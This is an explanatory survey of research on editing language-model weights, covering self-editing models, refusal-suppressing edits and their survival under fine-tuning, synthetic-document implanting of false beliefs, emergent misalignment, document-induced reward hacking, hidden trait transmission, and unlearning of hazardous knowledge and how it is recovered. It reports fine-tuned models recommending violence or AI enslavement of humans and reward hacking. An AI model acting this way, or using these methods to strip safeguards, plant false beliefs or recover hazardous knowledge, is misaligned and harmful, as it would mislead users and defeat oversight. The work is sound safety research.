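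AI-written edits may be able to add abilities in some cases. Gemma 3 270M may be too small for any brief intervention to help. Astra also wrote a network for the game Breakout that scored 517 points, against 25 for a network trained on 500 million steps of play, though its networks for two other games scored lower than the trained ones. For each game, Astra designed a strategy and translated it into weights. In Breakout, the strategy was to work out where the ball would land and move the paddle there. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) applies this approach to language models, using an AI agent to write new capabilities into their weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gave editor models sixteen worked examples of a task and up to fifty test runs, and compared their edits with prompting and fine-tuning on six tasks.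 Writing a computation into weights looks feasible when someone can state it explicitly, which is not the case for mathematical skill in general.

### Models that edit themselves

A model can also edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion weights. Each model received its graded answers to practice problems and could inspect its weights, write new values and run itself up to 20 times. The software blocked gradients.

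The 27-billion model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The unedited model's fault was again looping, and in one example it repeated a single sentence 549 times. In five of eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit after testing it. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over these sessions, but each session started from the original weights, so the improvements didn't build on one another. The experimenters had also supplied a function that calculates $W - a\,dd^\top W$, so the model had to find a direction and decide where to apply it, but didn't have to invent the method.

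The smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve anything, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The results suggest that the ability grows with scale, but there were too few sessions per size to show where it begins.

In a second task, the experimenters overwrote eight rows of one MLP matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with noise 200 times larger than the normal spread of the weights. The damaged copy solved no mathematics problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the faulty matrix and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33%. On image tasks, which the undamaged model hadn't used for the repair, the copy regained 83% of the original accuracy. Values this large are easy to spot, and shrinking them may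 account for much of the recovery.

*Self-WSP* (2026) relies more explicitly on search. A small model proposes one or two edits at a time to its own weights, and the program keeps an edit only if the edited model solves enough additional practice questions over two batches without doing worse on either. Later proposals come from the edited model, so the changes accumulate, unlike in Fan and colleagues' design.

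### Whether later fine-tuning undoes the edit

People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it for their own purposes. Glass and colleagues tested whether edits of the form $W \pm a\,dd^\top W$ survive such fine-tuning in five models of 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit made answers shorter, and the other weakened the models' safeguards by suppressing refusals of harmful requests. The team then trained the edited models in two ordinary ways, on a general set of worked answers and by reinforcement learning from a model of human preferences.

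| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After worked answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| Refusal rate | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Refusals largely returned after training on worked answers, although only about 0.1% of those examples contained a refusal. The worked answers didn't encourage long replies in a comparable way, and the brevity edit mostly held on average, but the results varied by model. The three Llama models stayed brief, while SOLAR-10.7B returned fully to its original length and Qwen3-14B went most of the way back. The two kinds of training used different data, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves edits better.

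The weights tell a different story from the behaviour. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the original writing along $d$ had come back:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that fine-tuning has fully reversed it. The average was 0.004 and the highest 0.0079, even in models whose behaviour had returned. Fine-tuning had restored the behaviour in another way, without reversing the edit. Finding the edit in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works, and anyone who relies on it has to test the behaviour again after any further training.

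## Adding specialised knowledge by narrow training

Editors teach a model a whole subject by training it on text, because rewriting one fact at a time works poorly at that scale. Medicine, or one company's software, consists of thousands of connected claims, and an expert has to apply them to questions that nobody listed beforehand. *Continued pretraining* continues the original next-token training with documents from one field. If the editor trains only a LoRA addition, the result is a *domain adapter*, a separate file that a user can attach or remove.

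The usual obstacle is a shortage of text. A field's guidelines or manuals may run to only a few million tokens, too few for a model to learn from reliably. Many recent methods therefore have another language model write more text from the same material. Researchers have tried this with both facts and false claims. False claims make it easier to tell whether the edit worked, because a model that asserts one has probably learned it from the edit.

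### Synthetic document finetuning

*Synthetic document finetuning* trains a model on many machine-written documents that all presuppose the same claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

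1. The editor prepares a *universe context*, several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasoning and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each type, and writes them.
3. A language model criticises each draft and revises it.
4. The editor puts a fixed tag in front of every document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
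5. The editor trains a LoRA addition on the mixture by next-token prediction.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

The universe context can settle questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

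### What makes the documents work

To test whether variety matters, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. These paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when the tester asked about the claim directly, but much worse when the model had to use the claim in another context. Presumably varied documents help because a recipe, a safety manual and an oven advertisement each connect the baking temperature to something else the model knows, whereas a paraphrase only repeats it.

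Realism mattered much less than consistency with the universe context and a clear statement of the claim. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the effect of training only for the most implausible claims. Implanting most claims took somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

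Without the web pages and the tag, the model tends to bring up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false claim about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. When every training document is about the drug, predicting mentions of it everywhere improves the model's accuracy. With web pages mixed in, that prediction is wrong for half the documents.

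The tag works differently. If the tag occupies tokens $x_1$ to $x_m$ and the document the rest, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The sum leaves out the tag, so the model doesn't learn to write it, but every prediction in the document depends on it. Training can therefore tie the habit of bringing up Relyvrio to the tag, which users never type, while the knowledge stays available without it. Using both the web pages and the tag removed much, but not all, of the unwanted talk about Relyvrio. The training also leaves traces in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text reduces these traces but also affects how well the model learns the claim.

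### Three methods on 24 false claims

A model may repeat a claim without acting on it, so Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, or how closely an implanted claim functions like something the model learned in its original training. ("Belief" here is shorthand for patterns in the model's answers and activations.) They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, spanning four levels of plausibility.

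| Grade | Claims | Example | Claims that a strict probe missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | All |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane to seal its own cracks | None |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

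The last column concerns synthetic documents only, and comes from a separate experiment with a smaller model, described below.

The researchers compared training on synthetic documents with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which limits weight changes to directions that barely affect stored facts. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence facts. A judge model then decided whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers from the scores.

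The researchers measured generality with tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claims introduced through either prompting or synthetic documents carried over to these tasks, but egregious claims did so less often in practical work like the oven code. Training on English documents also changed the model's answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

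AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often implanted one part of a story without the rest, and many more rewordings of each fact didn't help. AlphaEdit reads its key from a single token, and in a long sentence the activation at that token also contains information about all the words before it. Shortening the sentence to "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" removes this extra information, but also any indication of which amendment it was. AlphaEdit was designed for simple links between a subject and an object, so this result is compatible with its high scores on CounterFact.

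The methods differed more clearly when the researchers challenged the claim each model had learned. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

Models given false claims in a prompt often abandoned them when challenged. Asked what was wrong with its earlier answer about Kansas, one prompted model correctly recalled that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. This is to be expected, since a prompt leaves the original fact in the weights. The model trained on synthetic documents defended the false result in debate, saying that high turnout in rural counties had decided the vote. Models trained this way generally kept the false claims in every grade except the egregious one, where they abandoned some.

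Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens didn't consistently help Qwen3-32B find the error either, and the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Beyond that length it only repeated itself, so the experiment is weak evidence about newer models that reason productively for far longer. Across several families of models from 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

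### What probes find

The third kind of test uses a *probe*, a simple classifier (here a linear one) that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 ordinary statements and then applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probes usually classed the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except, again, for the egregious claims. But this test isn't very demanding, since prompted claims could pass it even though the same models easily dropped them under questioning.

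The stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims by the same procedure and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic training. It still identified all the false claims except the eight in the table.

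The perfect result for recent events is weaker than it looks. Slocum and colleagues started from surprising real events and mostly implanted versions in which the events never happened. Those versions were already plausible to the unedited model, so the training had little to change. Detecting an implanted claim also doesn't prove that the claim is shallow, because the probe seems to have relied partly on words for surprise, which were far more common in the synthetic documents than on web pages.

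### Why implausible claims stay brittle

The model that had learned inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the same law, it identified the law as false. The training had evidently added the new law without erasing the old one, and the model used one or the other depending on how the question was worded.

How firmly a model adopts a claim is fairly predictable before training. Slocum and colleagues recorded the probability the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions, which accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted the outcome less well.

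A likely reason is that the documents leave more related knowledge in place for the inverse square law than for the Kansas vote. The law appears in many textbooks and worked problems in the original training text, and much of what the model knows about orbits depends on it. Any of this can lead the model back to the old law when a prompt asks for contradictions. Far fewer texts discuss the Kansas vote, and little else follows from it.

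The experiments with different amounts of text fit this explanation. Egregious claims gained most from additional documents, and they also needed variety. With the amount of training held constant, 2,000 documents repeated many times worked as well as 40,000 distinct ones for the more plausible claims. For an egregious claim about a programming habit, using the smaller set reduced belief from 80% to 50%. However, the nine claims graded egregious include both the cake temperature and the claim that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall, so their average hides large differences.

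### Teaching true knowledge, and the comparison with retrieval

Most people who want a specialist model have true documents and could more easily use retrieval, which puts relevant passages in the prompt. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to put the same knowledge into the weights had rarely matched retrieval.

Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on short stories, clinical documents and financial documents. For the stories, they trained Llama on either rewritten documents or generated questions with answers. With both approaches, performance levelled off as the amount of text grew, and the best result remained 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms. Training on an equal mix of the two outperformed retrieval.

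Han and colleagues propose that documents mainly supply facts, while questions mainly teach the model how to recall them. To test this, they combined documents about the stories with questions about the clinical files. The model learned the stories better than it did from documents alone, so some of what it learned from the questions did not depend on their subject. Questions about the stories worked better still. The answers also had to include a short explanation, because accuracy was poor without one.

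Variety mattered, as it did with false claims. When a model rewrites the same story hundreds of times, the style varies but the topics tend to repeat. Han and colleagues gave the writing model a different question to focus on each time, so the documents covered more of the content, which improved the scores further.

| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (QuaLITY) | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
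| | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Clinical (LongHealth) | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Finance (FinanceBench) | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of six cases, but mostly by small margins. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so training led there by about seven questions with Llama and trailed by five with Qwen. The results for combining training and retrieval, in the last column, are more convincing. The combination scored highest every time and beat retrieval alone by an average of 5.9 points, which suggests that a model with some knowledge of a field makes better use of the passages it receives.

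This takes a great deal of text. The 265 stories contain about 1.6 million tokens, and the training text for them ran to 700 million. Each doubling of the training text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Going from 350 to 700 million tokens, without the focusing questions, added a little under two points. Larger models learn more from each token. From fitted curves, Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion weights needs 102 times as much text as the original to match retrieval, and one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much.

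It is less clear how much narrow training harms a model's other abilities. Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model forget others, as happened in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues added ordinary web text, at a rate of 10%, to limit such forgetting, but they tested only the new knowledge. Anyone choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval would need to know what fine-tuning made the model forget, since retrieval leaves the weights unchanged.

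### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on other subjects, though the effect sometimes weakens on less related ones. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still influenced practical tasks.

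Training on text about a behaviour can also change how a model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to *reward hack*, meaning to get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The documents contained no demonstrations, yet training on them made reward hacking more common in some cases and less common in others. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that synthetic documents can do more than add facts.

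The best-known case is emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that preventative steering largely blocked in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who discovered it, describe the main experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended.

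They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. In 20% of cases, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as recommendations of violence, praise for Nazi ideology or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%, while weaker models were almost unaffected.

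The control experiments are the most informative part:

- A model trained on secure code showed no similar effect, so the cause isn't fine-tuning on code as such.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests didn't produce it either. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests, but volunteered harmful answers to innocent ones.
- The same insecure code did no comparable damage when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes.

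Betley and colleagues infer from the last control that the apparent intention behind an answer matters more than its content. Code that secretly harms the user is evidence of a malicious assistant, and the model learns to continue text as such an assistant would.

Betley and colleagues produced misalignment without code, by training a model only on number sequences. Another model, instructed to be evil, had written the sequences, which often contained numbers such as 666. The trained model's misalignment was strongest when a question had the same format as the training examples, so a tester who asks only ordinary questions may underestimate it. Other teams used bad medical, financial and sporting advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers in Llama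 3.3 70B from zero to 40.7%. Steering the trained model towards honesty, with a vector taken from the original model, reduced the share to between 21% and 24%.

### Explanations and doubts

Soligo and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a survey failed to predict this result. A model can fit a set of bad medical advice either by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by learning to be harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution fits the training data more closely and survives random disturbances better, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

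An earlier account of that project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how to reach the narrow solution by penalising any change in the model's predictions on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

One explanation for why models learn general harmfulness so easily is that they already contain the necessary parts. Betley and colleagues cite research that used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, and unrelated prompts then activate it. Safety training can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues also found misalignment in a model that had received none, although its answers were hard to judge because they were all in code. The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,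 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

The persona explanation also fits a result from the work on false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations under an instruction that called the claims false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. As with the insecure code for teaching, the instruction explained the training examples, so the model's ordinary character didn't have to change.

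Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it, but found it very sensitive to details of the data. Most of the rapid recovery that a misaligned model seemed to make after a few good examples came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual test can count a general loss of ability as misalignment. Rates such as 20% and 40.7% therefore show that an effect occurred, but they are a poor basis for comparing models or datasets.

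Inspecting training data may not reveal that it can make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned by training on insecure code to generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

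## Removing specialised knowledge

A developer may want a model to lose knowledge that is hazardous (how to attack a power grid), private (a patient's diagnosis) or copyrighted (the text of a novel). *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, that knowledge. Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law, as Li, Pan and colleagues note in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), and most early methods erased particular records or facts. Knowledge of a whole field is harder to remove because nobody can list every sentence the model should forget.

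### What counts as removed

In the weakest form of removal, the model doesn't give the information when someone asks for it directly. In a stronger form, people also can't easily recover it by rephrasing the question, pressing the model or training it a little more. In the strongest form, the model no longer contains the information.

How thoroughly a developer needs to remove knowledge depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps a model on its own servers decides who may train it further, and Li and colleagues point out that it can apply unlearning just before deploying the model. The publisher of an open-weight model can't control further training, so it must remove the knowledge or at least make it very expensive to restore.

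*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses several kinds of question to distinguish forgetting from avoidance. One question is how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. The reverse question is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. A model that has only learned to avoid giving the number when someone names the Challenger may still answer the reverse question. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of the questions about it.

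A model that passes such a test may still have the knowledge, since some other question might reveal it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearning in two-layer networks, where researchers can inspect the weights directly for stored knowledge. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so any evidence that one has lost knowledge is indirect.

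### Raising the loss

Most methods need a *forget set* $D_f$ of texts on the unwanted subject and a *retain set* $D_r$ of texts that the model should handle as before. Let $\ell(x;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on text $x$, which is high when the model finds the text improbable. *Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards and raises this loss on the forget set. By itself it soon damages everything else, so *gradient difference* (GradDiff) also holds the loss down on the retain set:

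$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\ell(x;\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\ell(x;\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain set. Because $\ell$ has no upper limit, training can always improve the first term by making the forget texts less probable, and if it continues for long enough, this term outweighs the second.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) replaces the first term with one that levels off:

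$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades. With $\beta = 1$, a text whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value gets about 2% of the initial push.

Both objectives make certain texts improbable but don't constrain what changes inside the model. The easiest way to meet them may be to leave the knowledge in place and block it just before the output.

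### RMU

Li and colleagues' method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), works on the activations instead. It fine-tunes the model so that text on the forget topic produces meaningless activations at one layer, while other text produces the same activations as before:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_f}\,\lVert h'(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in D_r}\,\lVert h'(t) - h(t) \rVert^2$$

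For a token $t$, $h(t)$ is the original model's activation at the chosen layer and $h'(t)$ is the edited model's. The editor draws the unit vector $u$ at random before training and then keeps it fixed. The constant $c$ makes the target large, because large activations in an early layer seem hard for later layers to process. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

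The forget set consisted of biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues did not train on the test questions, because they aimed to remove knowledge of a field using only a limited sample of it.

### Scores on WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* introduces WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) to test the method. WMDP is a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The published version of the paper has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157. Writing the questions cost more than $200,000. They cover knowledge that leads up to truly dangerous details or is closely related to them, but leave out the details themselves. Experts withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on those was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both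 before and after unlearning.

| Accuracy before → after RMU | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing gives 25% on the biology questions, so RMU removed more than four fifths of Zephyr's lead over guessing. It lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by one point. Three earlier methods did much worse on the same model. SCRUB, the most effective of them at removing biology knowledge, left accuracy on the biology questions at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score to 51.2%.

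Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models kept knowledge that their answers might not reveal. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict the right answers, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that broke the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, though they tried it on just one prompt per field. Neither result shows that the weights had lost the knowledge. RMU scrambles activations, so a probe that reads them would probably fail even if the layers above could still have produced the answer. Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers.

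### How much comes back

Later tests supported this suspicion. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a very small amount of further training, even on unrelated text, restores most of the hazardous abilities that RMU suppressed. In another experiment, researchers changed an unlearned model's activations but not its weights. Its accuracy on the biology questions rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, so the weights must still have contained nearly all the knowledge the test measures. The survey cites the conclusion that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

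*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested several unlearning methods by removing a direction from the models' activations. Accuracy on the biology questions rose substantially for RMU, and NPO regained 64% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. MMLU scores didn't change and removing random directions had no significant effect, which suggests that the intervention released specific knowledge. GradDiff and a variant of NPO showed no confirmed recovery, which is mildly encouraging, but a different kind of intervention might still recover the knowledge.

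Prompting alone can recover some unlearned knowledge, since an edit that blocks the usual way of retrieving a fact may leave other ways open. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO typically revised their answers when a second message told them to correct themselves, and it concluded that single-question tests can overstate forgetting. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with questions that require combining several facts. On most of the models tested, all five unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, leaked more knowledge on the combined questions.

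*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a post by Microsoft researchers, also reports that standard tests suggested a model had forgotten information when changed questions and strategic prompts could still draw it out. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

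### A look inside 23 unlearned models

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, published a study of how unlearning produces low scores. They took public models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and compared each MLP neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

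*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the detailed figures. In the usual test, the model sees four lettered options and picks a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, as if they were guessing. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the wording of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

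This comparison also has a weakness. Some right answers can be recognised from their wording, for example because they are longer or more carefully phrased than the others, so a model could keep ranking them first without knowing anything about cybersecurity. The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in a few of the models, restoring only several dozen neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place, a change too small to have plausibly taught the models those answers.

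Examining the neurons also showed how the methods hide knowledge. In one group of models, text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal computation, much like the trigger of a *backdoor*, a hidden response that a particular kind of input sets off. This group includes the models made with the methods that look most successful on the usual test. RMU would be expected to have this effect, because its objective trains the model to respond to a topic with one fixed, meaningless vector.

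Unlearning can in effect steer a model away from its own knowledge through a fairly simple change in its activations. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions along a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer came first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

The other group blocks the answer near the output. It includes gradient ascent, NPO, a simplified NPO called SimNPO, and TAR, a method meant to withstand further training. The right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. The loss-based objectives allow this shortcut. Training produces it by making certain neurons that fire on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times more active with TAR.

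An earlier experiment, by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in 2024, supported a similar conclusion without examining the models' internals. They took models that were supposed to have unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first ones. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the retraining didn't include the answers, the models must have retained them through unlearning.

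Nine of the 23 models did not rank the right answer first on most questions, so the study doesn't show that unlearning always fails. It covers only one field and one set of questions, but it helps explain why real removal is difficult. In the companion study, which used ordinary facts, making a model lose a fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts, according to 凤凰网. After the researchers intervened on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, presumably because the remaining clues still pointed to a great Latin American writer. Many of these neurons also help recall other facts, so deleting a whole field neuron by neuron would damage much else.

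### Making unlearning last longer

Several recent methods try to make the change harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets the minor components of a model's activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary little. After unlearning, a model scored 25.9% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and retraining it on the removed subject raised the score by 5.7 points to 31.6%. When two variants of the method targeted other components, retraining raised the score by about 17 points.

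The contrast is smaller than those gains suggest. The variants started at about 20%, below chance, and ended at about 37%. The advantage in final scores was five or six points. A score below chance is also a warning sign, because a model that picks the right answer less often than guessing would may well be recognising it.

Making removal resistant to relearning can reduce a model's general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compared four methods on Zephyr-7B, each tuned so that the model scored about 25% on WMDP. With three of them, the model kept an MMLU score of about 54%. With the fourth, which was designed to resist relearning, the score fell to 41%, little more than half as far above the 25% expected from guessing.

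### Confining knowledge during training

Unlearning starts from a model whose knowledge is already spread through its weights. *Gradient routing* prevents this by deciding during the original training where the knowledge will go. The developer reserves some of the weights, $\theta_f$, for the unwanted subject and leaves the rest, $\theta_r$, for everything else. When the model trains on a text labelled as belonging to that subject, the program blocks the update to $\theta_r$:

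$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\ell, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After training, the developer deletes $\theta_f$, and the knowledge should go with it. Keeping a second copy with $\theta_f$ intact would provide a full version for approved users, such as virologists, from the same training run.

Labels contain errors, so if the labelled texts are left out of training, some texts on the subject still get through and train the whole model. With routing, the reserved weights already handle the subject, so an unlabelled text on it tends to change them more than the other weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confirmed this by measuring the size of the updates in a successor method called *selective gradient masking*.

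One experiment compared ways of removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. One filter dropped only articles classed as biology, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Selective gradient masking was better than either filter at removing knowledge of biology while keeping other knowledge. When some labels were wrong, selective gradient masking and the original gradient routing both removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did.

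Results are weaker on tests of durability. *Gradient Routing* (2024) retrained its models on 64 texts about the removed subject and measured how much of the knowledge returned. Filtering resisted this retraining best. Routing was about as resistant as RMU after correcting for the general damage routing did, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The models had only 28 million weights, so it is uncertain how well these results would hold for models large enough to be useful.

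### Filtering the training data

The best evidence for lasting removal comes from models that never read the material. Filtering is not an edit in the usual sense, since it means training from scratch, but it provides a standard for judging edits. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. The filter has two stages:

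1. A program searches every document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from specialist papers. It passes any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 91% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained on documents that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and rejects those likely to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. In the stricter version, the developers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

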